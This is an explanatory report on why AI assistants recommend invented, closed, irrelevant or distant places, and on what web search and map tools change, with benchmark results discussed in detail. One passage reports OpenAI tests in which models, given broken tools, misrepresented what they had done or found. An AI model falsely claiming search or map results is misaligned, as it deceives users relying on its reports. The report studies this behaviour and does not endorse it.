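# Web search in AI assistants: invented places, irrelevant places and places too far away

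## How an assistant answers a request for a nearby place

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can answer a question about where to eat, shop or stay from what their underlying model retained in training, or they can first search the web or a map database. These two methods lead to different errors. The assistant may recommend a café that never existed, one that has closed, or one that is an hour's walk away.

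A user who asks for a quiet vegetarian café that takes reservations and is within a ten-minute walk has given five constraints, which are conditions that a recommendation must meet. A sixth, unstated constraint is that the café must be open when the user arrives. The assistant also needs a starting point to judge what is within a ten-minute walk. The starting point is part of the user context, which is whatever the assistant knows about the user, such as their location, means of travel, time, budget and needs.

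### Answering from memory

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, which continuations of a text are likely. It writes an answer by producing likely words one after another. The probability of an answer y given a request x is usually written P_θ(y | x), where θ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The parameters contain no list of cafés that anyone could check. Whatever the model can state without looking it up is its parametric memory. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) used the term to distinguish a model's parameters from a "non-parametric" memory outside them, in that case an index of Wikipedia that, unlike the parameters, could be swapped for a newer version. The survey *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026) describes purely parametric models as inherently static,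 so their parameters don't reflect a café opening or closing after training.

How does an invented café come out of this? Café recommendations have a form, and the form is easy to learn: a plausible name, a real street, a line about the cakes. Which name belongs on which street is much harder, because no rule predicts it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse arbitrary facts of this kind, with birthdays as their example. They compare writing a valid statement with an easier task, answering yes or no to "is this statement valid?", on a test set that is half valid statements and half plausible errors. They then prove a lower bound:

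err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

Here err is the share of a model's output that is wrong, err_iiv is the model's error rate on the yes-or-no task, V is the set of valid statements, E is the set of plausible errors, and δ is a calibration term that they argue is small after the first stage of training. A birthday has 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |V| / |E| is close to zero, and the model's error rate when writing is at least about twice its error rate when judging. So if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has completed only that first stage should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

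A small café's opening hours probably can't be predicted from other facts and appear on few pages. *PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark built on concepts that do not exist, summarises earlier research which found that the rarer a concept is in the training data, the more likely a model is to fabricate information about it.

The model could reply that it has no reliable answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers' tests discourage this, since most of them award a point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank or an "I don't know". A guess therefore never lowers the score, and models tuned to do well on such tests keep guessing.

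The result is fabrication, which means stating as fact something that has no basis in the world or in any source. In the running example, the assistant could invent a whole café. It could also invent a detail about a real one, such as a booking policy or an "eight-minute walk", which is called attribute fabrication. Even without a search engine, a model relying on memory can also suggest a real place that is too far away. It may well name a famous vegetarian restaurant on the far side of the city, because that restaurant appears in far more text than the modest place around the corner.

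### Answering with web search

Web search grounding means having the model search the web and base its answer on the pages found. It is a form of retrieval-augmented generation, which one can write as

P(y | x) = Σ_d P(d | x) · P(y | x, d)

where d is a document. The factor P(d | x) covers retrieval, the finding of candidate pages or place records for the request. The factor P(y | x, d) covers writing an answer from the request and the document together. A commercial assistant does not literally compute this sum over the web, but the split is worth keeping in mind: an answer can follow its documents faithfully when they were the wrong documents for the request.

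Google's developer documentation for Gemini describes the process in five steps. The system receives the prompt, and the model assesses whether a search could improve the answer, generates one or more queries and processes the results. The system then returns a response with citations. OpenAI's and Anthropic's search tools work in much the same way, and errors can occur at every step.

Errors can enter before any search takes place. According to Anthropic's *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough. OpenAI's *Web search* also describes searching as optional unless the developer requires it. A request for a café that is open and takes bookings ought to trigger a search. If it doesn't, the whole reply comes from what the model learned in training, with all the errors described above, and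 the lack of citations may be the user's only hint.

Next the model writes the query. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives a similar example, in which a user asks for good restaurants "near me" and the user's internet address points to the San Francisco area. ChatGPT may search for "top restaurants San Francisco", or for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco" if its saved memories include that the user is vegan. The second query keeps the diet, but both widen "near me" to the whole city. The running example could easily become "best vegetarian cafés San Francisco", which leaves out the quiet, the reservations and the ten-minute limit. A constraint left out here affects the answer only if a later step checks it. The query is imprecise about location partly because the developer tools of OpenAI and Anthropic take the user's location as a city, region, country or time zone, although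 Google also accepts coordinates for its search grounding.

The search engine then ranks the results, and their order largely determines which ones the answer mentions. OpenAI says that ChatGPT ranks results on multiple factors meant to favour relevant and reliable information, and that a website is eligible only if it allows OpenAI's crawler, the program that collects pages. The café around the corner may therefore be left out because it has no website or blocks the crawler, while a magazine's list of the city's ten best vegetarian cafés ranks near the top. The user cannot tell from the answer that the café is missing.

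The model then reads what the search returned, but seldom all of it. OpenAI treats searching, opening a page and finding text within a page as separate actions, and lets developers set how much search material the model receives. With newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude can write and run code that filters the results before they enter its context window, the text it can work from at one time. This removes a good deal of irrelevant text, but it could also remove the one line about a café closing for refurbishment. The page may also be old. Anthropic's results include the date a site was last updated, which helps, but a café can go out of business without anyone changing its website.

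The model then chooses among the candidates. A relevance failure is recommending a real place that does not meet the request in kind, price, opening status or another condition apart from distance. An example is a vegetarian café with a live band every evening, if the user asked for a quiet one. A distance failure is recommending a real place farther away than the user can or wants to travel, such as a café that meets every other condition but is a forty-minute walk away. Neither failure involves fabrication, and everything the assistant says about the place may be true.

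The model can still invent details at the last step, when it writes the answer. If it has found a page about a real café and the user asked about walking, it may say the café is a short walk away, without any source, because that fits the request. Kalai and colleagues note that their analysis of errors also applies to models with search and retrieval. Citations make such additions easier to catch. Google returns data linking parts of the answer to web sources, so a developer can see which parts have no link. But OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and advises users to open the source and check.

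### What a café's web page can establish

A web page about a café is decent evidence that the café exists, or at least once did. Agreement among pages by independent authors, such as a menu and a review, is stronger evidence, but directories that copy one another add little. When a language model names a café from memory, there is no comparable evidence that the café exists.

How far away a café is depends on where the reader is, which the writer of the café's web page didn't know. Google asks restaurant owners who use its *Data Highlighter*, a tool for labelling information on websites, to mark facts such as the name, address, telephone number and opening hours. The address is only one of the two locations needed to work out the distance. Some pages also say that the café is five minutes from the station, but this only helps readers who are starting from there.

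To work out the walking time to an address, an assistant needs the user's position and the network distance, which is the length of the shortest usable route along streets and paths, not the straight-line distance. Calculating this requires map data and has its own difficulties, and reading more web pages cannot replace it.

### Map services and other spatial tools

A spatial tool is software that the model can call to locate places, measure distances, compute routes or list places within an area. A map service returns records with fixed fields, whereas web search returns pages. Google's *Place Data Fields (New)* lists fields for a place's location, business status, current opening hours, whether it takes reservations and whether it serves vegetarian food. These fields cover much of the running example, though a place that serves vegetarian food is not necessarily a vegetarian café. No field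 records whether a place is quiet. The closest information is in the fields for live music and suitability for watching sports, and in customer reviews.

Google's *MCP Tools Reference* describes a map search tool for AI models that takes a text query and, optionally, a centre point with a radius. The circle only biases the results towards an area, so it cannot enforce a ten-minute limit. The tool returns five places by default and ten at most, with their coordinates and a link to driving directions. Information about atmosphere, which might include whether a place is quiet, requires an extra setting that is off by default. The nearest match may not come first. Google's *Search for nearby places & explore the area* explains that Google Maps ranks local results mainly on relevance, distance and prominence, and that a business farther away can rank higher if it seems more likely to have what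 the user wants.

Routing is a separate function from place search. Google offers developers a service that gives models travel times and distances as well as places. An assistant might have place search without routing, or it might have both and call only one.

Products combine these sources. *Using Maps in AI Assistants*, a hands-on comparison from September 2025, described Gemini as combining web search with Google Maps data and Perplexity as combining it with TripAdvisor listings, though the products have changed since. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can now show table availability from the booking services OpenTable, Resy and Yelp, which would be a better way to check whether a table can be reserved than most web pages. Saying that "the assistant had search" is therefore a rather vague description of an experiment, since a correct walking time, for example, may have come from a routing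 service.

### Two claims that need different evidence

People often claim both that web search stops assistants from inventing places and that it leads them to suggest places that are irrelevant or too far away, but either claim could be true without the other.

To test the fabrication claim, a tester gives the same model the same requests with search on and with search off, then checks whether each place exists and whether each stated detail has a basis. The tester can check that a café exists without knowing anything about the user.

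The claim about relevance and distance takes more information to test, because the tester has to check every real place against the full request, a starting point and a time of day. This test also needs a comparison without search, since an assistant relying on memory can also send people across town. Simply counting the unsuitable places can mislead. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an assistant without search recommends ten cafés: four invented, three real but too far away and three good. With search, it recommends no invented cafés, five that are too far away and five good ones. The number too far away rises from three to five, but half of the real cafés are too far away both times, so search made the selection no worse. The number rose because search replaced invented cafés with real ones, some of which were too far away.

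General tests of factual accuracy do not show how well an assistant answers a request for a nearby place either. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) separately tests answers from a model's parameters, answers found with a search tool and answers based on a supplied document. In the document test, it disqualifies responses that do not address the request, even if they are fully grounded in the document. For example, if a user asks for a summary of the key advantages and disadvantages of wind energy, a response that it is renewable and clean but has some challenges is disqualified. A list of real, properly cited cafés in the wrong district has the same defect. The search test is even less like a request for a quiet café nearby that is open now. It includes only questions with a unique answer that was unlikely to change within five years, and the café request meets neither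 condition.

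## How much fabrication web search removes

Web search should reduce invented cafés more than invented details about real ones. A search for a café that doesn't exist will probably return nothing to cite, but a model that finds a page about a real café can still invent details about it.

The main evidence comes from tests in which models must cite sources, and the same two kinds of error appear there. A model makes a reference failure when it cites a research paper that nobody wrote, and a content failure when it cites a real paper for something the paper does not contain, which is much like inventing a detail about a real café. The tests cover court cases, scientific papers, biographies and popular searches, but not place recommendations, so their percentages do not apply to cafés. Measuring invented places in local search requires separate tests.

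### Invented sources and misreported ones

*HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research questions and medical guidelines and 200 on coding. It is meant to be hard, so half of the research questions come from papers with only 5 to 30 citations. All the papers date from 2023 or earlier, though, so the tested models were probably trained on them. A second language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question instructs the tested model to support its factual claims with citations in the text.

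To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions from each domain except coding and drew five claims from each response, or at most 1,500 claims per model and domain. An automatic judge, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini-thinking, then searches the web for each claim in up to five rounds. It opens the full text of sources, including PDFs, and gives two verdicts: whether the cited source exists as described, and whether it supports the claim. A claim counts as hallucinated, the field's usual word for false or unsupported output, if either verdict is no. The hallucination rate is

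H = hallucinated claims / extracted and verifiable claims

In one of the researchers' examples of a content failure, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to support the claim that the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the questions must have answers that do not change over time.

Coding needs a different method because a response may define its own functions, and a judge that saw only one line could wrongly conclude that they don't exist. The judge reads the whole response and marks it as hallucinated if the code installs, imports or calls anything that doesn't exist. This check covered all 200 coding conversations, or 600 responses per model.

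Under its instructions for legal cases, the judge fails a reference for a wrong year or page number, and fails content that is only partly supported. Some reference failures are therefore real cases with a garbled citation, and a true statement with the wrong source also counts as hallucinated. As a result, the rates overstate how often material has no basis in any source.

Two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking the judge on more than 120 claims from ten responses to research questions. The judge agreed with their joint verdict on 97.0% of references but only 87.9% of contents. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% of references and 92.5% of contents. Their check covered only one of the four domains.

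Fan and colleagues tested two late-2025 models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2-thinking, with and without search. They did not test Google's Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links it returned.

| Hallucination rate (%) | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
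| Research questions | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

On average, search halved the rate for Opus and cut it by a little over a quarter for GPT. For the research questions, the researchers also report the two kinds of failure separately. The last row of the next table is the overall rate minus the reference failures, which leaves the claims that cite a real source that does not support them.

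| Research questions (% of claims) | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2-thinking, no search | GPT-5.2-thinking, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference failure | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Content failure | 83.9 | 29.5 | 73.8 | 51.6 |
| Real source, unsupported content | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |

Web search reduced reference failures (invented sources) by 82% for Opus and 77% for GPT, and content failures by a smaller proportion, 65% and 30%. In percentage points, however, Opus's content failures fell further than its reference failures (54 points against 32) because they started from a much higher level.

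A claim that cites a non-existent paper nearly always fails on content too, so content failures fell partly because there were fewer invented papers. The last row counts only claims that misreport a real paper, the closest counterpart to a wrong detail about a real café. Their share of all claims halved for Opus but barely changed for GPT, from 47.2% to 46.2%. Among GPT's claims that cited a real paper, the unsupported share fell from about 66% to 49%, but GPT also cited many more real papers, which offset most of that improvement.

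Opus may have done so much better because of the sources it used. Fan and colleagues observe that Claude cites far more encyclopaedic sources, whereas GPT more often retrieves research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they retrieved. That leaves a model with only the paper's title and perhaps its abstract, so any further detail it gives is a guess. The same problem could arise with a café whose menu is a PDF or a photograph.

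### Where search did not help

In two cells of the first table, the rate rose with search, from 33.5% to 35.6% for GPT on legal cases and from 25.7% to 29.0% for Opus on coding. With about 1,500 legal claims and 600 coding responses per setting, chance alone could produce gaps of this size, so neither rise is good evidence that search did harm. On legal cases, the amount of reasoning affected the rate more than search did. Without search, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with reasoning off, 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

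Still, these two cells show no benefit, though a user might have expected a large one. Working from memory, both models did best on legal cases and coding, so search had fewer errors to remove. That explains at most part of the result, because search halved GPT's rate on coding. Most of Opus's rise on coding came from the programming language Elixir, where its rate went from 23.3% to 32.0%. In R it stayed at 30.0%.

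The three-turn conversations also show that an early invention can persist. Outside coding, hallucination rates rose in later turns. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer to a research question reappeared in later answers. A user who asks "and does it have a garden?" about an invented café risks the same kind of error, because the model's first answer is part of the input for its second.

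Fan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions about invented or obscure things, such as the elevation of the nonexistent "Mount Everbriar". In art and research, where the researchers could compare the two directly, models often declined to answer about invented works but tended to guess about obscure real ones. The researchers suggest that an invented title has left no consistent trace in the training text, while an obscure real one has left just enough to make a guess worthwhile. If that is right, a model is more likely to invent details about a small café with a handful of reviews than about one a tester has made up. A search could find the missing facts about the real café.

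### OpenAI's tests with browsing on and off

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company's report on tests of the GPT-5 models, gives a second comparison of the same models with and without web access. It uses three sets of prompts that call for long answers. LongFact-Concepts covers broad concepts. LongFact-Objects covers specific things, which can include places, but its prompts are for descriptions, not recommendations. FActScore consists of prompts for biographies of notable people. OpenAI's o3 model graded each response by listing the relevant factual claims, checking them on the web in batches of ten, and marking each one true, false or unsure.

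OpenAI's charts show the following error rates for GPT-5-thinking and two earlier models, o3 and o4-mini, with browsing off and on.

| Claims with errors (%) | GPT-5-thinking, off | GPT-5-thinking, on | o3, off | o3, on | o4-mini, off | o4-mini, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact-Concepts | 1.1 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| LongFact-Objects | 1.4 | 0.8 | 7.9 | 5.1 | 9.6 | 4.1 |
| FActScore | 3.7 | 1.0 | 24.2 | 5.7 | 37.7 | 5.1 |

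Browsing removed roughly three-quarters or more of the errors in biographies. It helped much less on broad concepts, where o4-mini did slightly worse with browsing than without it. This fits the argument by Kalai and colleagues about arbitrary facts such as birthdays, since biographies are full of them. Search may help less with a café around the corner than with the notable people in FActScore, because far fewer pages cover the café.

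The effect is larger still when a question has one short answer. OpenAI found that, without web search, GPT-5-thinking answered 55% of SimpleQA's questions correctly and 40% wrongly, and declined to answer about 5%. With web search, its accuracy reaches 95.1%, according to figures that Fan and colleagues cite. They consider this close to the maximum possible, because an estimated 3% of the benchmark's answers are wrong.

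These figures apply only when the search tool works. OpenAI also gave models tasks that required a tool such as a web browser, then disabled the tool or made it return error codes. It classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, meaning that they misrepresented what the model had done or found, compared with 11% for GPT-5-thinking. An assistant may therefore write as though it had found something when its search failed, or state a walking time that its map tool never returned.

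### Newer models also make fewer errors

Search is only one reason current assistants invent less than those from a few years ago. In OpenAI's three tests, GPT-5-thinking with browsing off made fewer errors than o3 with browsing on: 1.1% against 4.5% on concepts, 1.4% against 5.1% on objects and 3.7% against 5.7% in biographies. The difference between an older assistant without search and a newer one with search therefore overstates the effect of search.

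Part of the improvement comes from models declining to answer more often when they don't know. On SimpleQA without the web, the small model GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly, compared with 24% for o4-mini. But it answered 26% incorrectly, compared with 75% for o4-mini, because it declined to answer about half of the questions. Someone looking for a café gets little help from "I don't know of one", but that is better than directions to a café that doesn't exist.

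The improvement has continued. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) compares two new ChatGPT models with their predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant, on three sets of prompts: conversations heavy in factual claims, those in which users had flagged an error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checked the responses for factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rate was roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna's error rate was over 60% lower on the medical, legal and financial questions and roughly 30% lower on the other two sets.

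The flagged conversations favour the new models a little, because OpenAI chose them for earlier models' mistakes. But Sol improved by about as much on the other two sets, so this choice probably explains little of the gain. OpenAI warns that it picked all three sets for their difficulty and that the rates do not describe ordinary use. The comparison is also between versions of the model, not between search settings. A newer version may remember more as well as make better use of search, and OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do both.

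### The 11% figure for Google's AI Overviews

In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found that the cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims in Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. They sent Google 55,393 trending queries between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and received 7,583 Overviews. They split these into 98,020 single claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. The figure is often repeated, and Popular Science misreported it as 11% of "results". *Does the Citation Matter?*, an October 2026 audit of Overviews on medical questions, correctly cites an 11% figure as a share of claims.

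The difference between a claim and a result matters a great deal here. An Overview contains about 13 claims on average, and only 41.9% of the Overviews that Xu and colleagues could check had support for every claim. The other 58.1% contained at least one claim without it. If each of n claims had the same independent chance p of lacking support, the share of answers with at least one such claim would be

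1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.11 and n = 13, this comes to about 78%. The real share is lower because the errors cluster, and in 64 Overviews no claim had support. The same arithmetic applies to a café recommendation that gives a name, an address, opening hours, a price range and a booking policy. Each detail may be quite reliable, but the chance that all of them are right is considerably lower.

Most of the 11% consists of claims that no cited page mentioned. These made up 7.0% of cases, while a cited page contradicted the claim in 2.7% and the cited pages disagreed with one another in 1.4%. One unmentioned claim was that a named ticket seller had tickets for the Coachella festival, when the cited pages named other sellers. Such a claim may be true, since it might have come from the model's training data or from a source that the Overview didn't cite.

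Some of these claims may have had support on pages that the researchers did not read, because they excluded social media and video sites such as Facebook and YouTube, which block automated reading. If every doubtful claim in an Overview that cites such a site were supported there, the rate would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because weather pages had changed by the time the researchers collected them, and because Google seems to take its forecasts from a data feed instead of the text of the cited page. A check of café opening hours could run into the same two problems.

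The study measures how often a search-based product makes unsupported claims, but does not compare it with a version without search. It is also a poor guide to local requests, because Xu and colleagues ran every query from a data centre in Northern Virginia, with no browsing history, and 51% of the queries were about sport. Food and drink accounted for 71 of the 7,583 Overviews, and travel and transport for 23.

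### Why the rates differ so much

Without search, GPT-5-thinking got between 1.1% and 3.7% of its claims wrong in OpenAI's three tests, and its average hallucination rate in HalluHard was 64.8%. Since the model is the same, nearly all of this gap must come from differences between the tests.

Much of the difference comes from the questions, because far fewer pages explain what a paper with a dozen citations found than cover a notable person's life or a broad concept. Within HalluHard, the same model's rate ranged from 41.2% on coding to 87.3% on research questions. A request for a café could fall at either end of that range, depending on whether it is for a famous café in Vienna or a new one in a suburb.

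The tests also count different things. OpenAI's grader lists every relevant factual claim, including easy ones such as a politician's nationality, which lower the rate. Fan and colleagues count only claims that come with a citation and say something specific about the source. Their judge fails a claim that the source supports only in part, whereas Xu and colleagues accept one that a page supports in vaguer terms. Such claims made up 4.4% of their total, and rejecting them would have raised their rate from 11.0% to 15.4%. Xu and colleagues also mention a 2025 evaluation of several models with web access, in which 50% to 90% of statements were not *fully* supported by the cited sources. OpenAI's tests check only whether a claim is true, not whether a citation supports it.

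Then there is the judge. All three groups used a language model for most of the checking, and each compared its judge with people in a different way:

- Xu and colleagues used xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. It matched human verdicts on 98 of 100 claims, and both mistakes were too lenient.
- Fan and colleagues' judge matched people on 87.9% of content verdicts. An older checker called SAFE, which reads only the short extracts on a search results page, managed 81.8% on the same claims.
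- OpenAI reports 75% agreement for a grader that it used on ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Its staff looked into the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

These percentages don't rank the judges, because the claims differed in difficulty. Checking whether a web page mentions a ticket seller is easier than checking whether a technical paper supports a sentence about its method. The percentages do suggest caution about small differences between models or settings. The judge's mistakes could explain a change of two or three points, but Opus's fall from 84.0% to 29.6% on research questions is far too large for that.

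A developer's own figure can also change when the model hasn't. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that Astra's stated hallucination rate had dropped from 4.2% to 2% within hours, and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the models' performance. Sol's rate was about three times Astra's in the first version and nearly five times Astra's in the second.

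## Real places that are the wrong answer, and whether search causes them

An assistant asked for a café may suggest a real place that has closed permanently, is in the wrong part of town, isn't a café or fails another condition in the request. Each of these four errors needs a different check, and so does inventing a place.

| Error | What is wrong | What a tester needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Invented | No such business exists or ever did | Whether there is any evidence of the business |
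| Permanently closed | The business existed but no longer trades | Its status today |
| Wrong location | It trades, but outside the area or distance requested | Its position, and the area or starting point in the request |
| Wrong category | It is in the right place but is another kind of business | What it sells |
| Breach of a constraint | It is the right kind of business in the right place but fails another condition | The full request, condition by condition |

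Only an invented place counts as fabrication. A wrong location is a distance failure, and the rest are relevance failures.

A single suggestion can have several faults. For example, someone who wanted a nearby café might get a cocktail bar that is across town and closed, which is three errors. To avoid counting that suggestion three times, a tester can go down the table and record only the first error that applies. The order is also practical, because a tester has to know that a place exists before measuring the distance to it.

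Some cases are hard to classify. A café that closed years ago may no longer appear on maps and so look invented, even though old reviews gave the model a basis for naming it. A café that closes on Mondays is still in business, but suggesting it on a Monday fails the user's unstated requirement that it be open. A café one street outside the district the user named might be two minutes' walk away, while another inside the district is half an hour away, so a tester who checks only the district learns little about walking time.

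### How VOYGR tested requests for places

VOYGR's *LLM Local Search Benchmark*, from early 2026, has examples of all five errors. VOYGR sells a service that checks whether a business exists and is still operating, so it benefits if developers believe assistants get this wrong. But it tested the same models with search on and off, which few others have done for places.

In February and March 2026, VOYGR ran 345 prompts about places in more than 50 cities, roughly 70% of them outside the United States and Western Europe. Of the prompts, 105 asked for places to discover, 100 for details of a place, 80 for a plan or directions, 30 for help dealing with a business, such as booking a table, and 30 for something to share with others. VOYGR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 each with search on and with it off. It presumably tested Perplexity's Sonar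 Pro, a model built around search, only with search on. That makes seven configurations and 2,415 answers.

Each answer could earn 100 points:

- 20 for completeness, meaning the right number of results in the right format
- 40 for accuracy, meaning that the places are real, open and where the model puts them
- 30 for matching the user's constraints
- 10 for plausibility, meaning that a knowledgeable local would find the answer sensible.

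A place has a fatal flaw if it is invented, permanently closed or in the wrong neighbourhood. Such a place scores zero for accuracy and counts double in the denominator.

| Model, with search on | Total score | Accuracy (%) | Constraint match (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 90.7 | 92 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.4 | 92 | 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 85.9 | 89 | 76 |
| Sonar Pro | 80.4 | 86 | 69 |

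With search on, every model scored 7 to 17 points lower on constraints than on accuracy, so these models were better at finding real places than at finding the places people had asked for.

The difference is widest for a request for affordable rooftop bars in Gangnam, a wealthy district of Seoul. Claude with search scored 99% for accuracy because all five of its bars existed. It got only 12 of the 30 points for constraints, and no other model got more, because half of the suggestions were champagne lounges with $30 cocktails. VOYGR points out that an affordable rooftop bar in Gangnam is nearly a contradiction in terms, and that no model told the user so. The scoring is lenient here, because Claude's answer, if it was complete, earned about 72 points before any for plausibility, even though a person on a budget could hardly use the list.

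The remaining errors came from other prompts. When asked for the top five yoga studios in Portland's Hawthorne District, Claude without search invented four, along with class prices and instructor details. A request for cantinas in Mexico City's Condesa neighbourhood returned real ones in Centro and Coyoacán. A request for tobacco shops returned shopping malls and a supermarket.

VOYGR's accuracy score understates the share of places without a fatal flaw, because it counts fatally flawed places double and also deducts points for smaller mistakes. VOYGR concludes that even the best model recommends an invented, closed or wrongly located place "8% of the time", which looks like 100% minus GPT-5.2's accuracy of 92%. If a share x of the places had a fatal flaw and the others earned full marks, the score would be (1 − x) / (1 + x), so a score of 92% would mean that about 4% were flawed. Gemini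 also scored 92%, and VOYGR puts its rate of fatal flaws at 1.6%.

### What search changed in VOYGR's scores

Search helped most with discovery, the task closest to a request for a café, where VOYGR reports gains of 10 to 21 points. On the 30 prompts about booking and other dealings with a business, GPT-5.2's score rose slightly with search, from 87.8 to 88.9, but Gemini's fell from 84.0 to 78.7 and Claude's from 89.6 to 84.1.

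These losses have little to do with sending people to the wrong place, although VOYGR presents them as examples of search sometimes making models worse. Without search, the models gave step-by-step advice, such as calling the restaurant and asking for a window seat, while Gemini and Claude with search tended to recite facts about the restaurant. Chance could also plausibly produce a five-point gap, since thirty prompts is a small sample and the two models' scores with search had standard deviations of 16 to 18 points across all prompts.

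In a forum post announcing the benchmark, yamarkov, a member of VOYGR's team, put the gain from search on discovery at about 8 points, less than the bottom of the published range. With search off, 75% of Gemini's discovery answers were cut off mid-sentence because the model's reasoning had used up the space allowed for the answer. Unfinished lists lose points for completeness, so part of Gemini's apparent gain may simply come from fewer answers being cut off.

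The judge is another reason for caution. VOYGR used Gemini to extract the places from each answer, check them against Google Search and Google Maps, and award the points. Gemini therefore scored its own answers as well as its rivals', using data from Google, which also supplies its search results. It ranked GPT-5.2 first, which is evidence against a strong bias towards its own answers. When a check repeatedly failed, VOYGR's software switched off the judge's search tools one by one, so some answers were scored without the search checks VOYGR had intended.

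Google's data can also be wrong. In the comments on ymarkov's *Launch HN* post announcing VOYGR, one person called Google Maps unreliable in Korea, where people use the local services Naver and Kakao. Another had found places in Brazil that were marked as open but had closed permanently.

None of this makes the examples false. The constraint scores also seem to be the part of the benchmark that least serves VOYGR's interests, because its product could have detected the invented yoga studios but not that a Gangnam lounge was too expensive.

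VOYGR combines invented, closed and wrongly located places in one rate, which is the main limitation in using it to judge what search causes. Without search, that rate ran from 12% to 22%, and Claude's was about one place in five. With search, Perplexity's was 12%. The public summary doesn't divide these rates by type of error, and it gives constraint scores only with search on, so it cannot show whether the real places were more often too far away when the models searched.

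### Closed places

An assistant with web search can still fail to check whether a restaurant has closed, although search should help because the web is newer than the model's training data. VOYGR asked all seven configurations for help booking a table at Proper, a permanently closed restaurant in Buenos Aires, and all seven gave booking advice. The configurations without search made the same mistake as those with it, so search can't have introduced it. Because the user had named the restaurant, the test measured whether a model would check a given place, not whether it would pick a closed one from many.

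*Invisible to the Machine* (Pitenin, 2026), a much larger audit, measured how often assistants themselves suggest closed places. Pitenin compiled a list of 4,776 cafés, restaurants and bars in and around Canggu and Ubud in Bali, Indonesia. Over seven days, Pitenin repeatedly sent 96 requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, all with search on. The 2,208 answers mentioned venues 12,439 times. Norly, which sells review-management and AI-visibility tools to hospitality businesses, paid for the study, but Pitenin published the analysis plan before collecting the main data.

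Only one name, with 10 mentions (0.08%), was probably invented. Fourteen permanently closed venues accounted for 93 mentions, or about 0.7%. Pitenin concludes that the practical problem is out-of-date information, not invention. That conclusion is less certain because about 1,340 mentions, or 11%, matched no venue that Pitenin could confirm. Many are probably alternative names for real places, as 941 other unmatched mentions turned out to be, but some could be invented, so 0.08% is a minimum and not a firm estimate.

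About 59 mentions were of real venues outside both study areas. In another 69 cases, the assistant recommended a venue in Ubud to someone asking about Canggu, or the reverse, though the two are too far apart to reasonably walk between. Some of these may be matching errors. If none are, they make up about 1% of mentions, and a wrong location was at least as common as a closure.

Closed venues survive in the results because their reviews, blog posts and places on "best of" lists stay online, and a venue that closes rarely publishes anything to correct them. Pitenin found that venues with many reviews, a website and mentions elsewhere are the most likely to enter an answer. A user of VOYGR's checking service found that it described a place as both nonexistent and "open". ymarkov explained that the second label reflects only whether there is enough evidence of closure, and a place that doesn't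 exist has probably left none. An assistant makes the same mistake if it assumes a venue is open because it found no closing notice.

ymarkov also states that 25% to 30% of places "churn" every year. If that meant closures, and an assistant picked at random from a two-year-old list, between 44% and 51% of its suggestions would have closed. Pitenin's 0.7% is nowhere near that. Churn may include openings, moves and changes of name, and well-documented venues may last longer than most, so the figure is a poor guide to how often an assistant will send someone to a locked door.

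Travellers' own reports sound worse. In a survey by the travel company Greetwell, 16% of travellers who had used or tried AI for travel said it had recommended something that didn't exist, 10% a business that had permanently closed and 17% something that was wrong for their request. These are shares of people who had ever had the problem, not shares of recommendations. Someone who finds an empty shopfront may also be unable to tell whether the restaurant closed or never existed.

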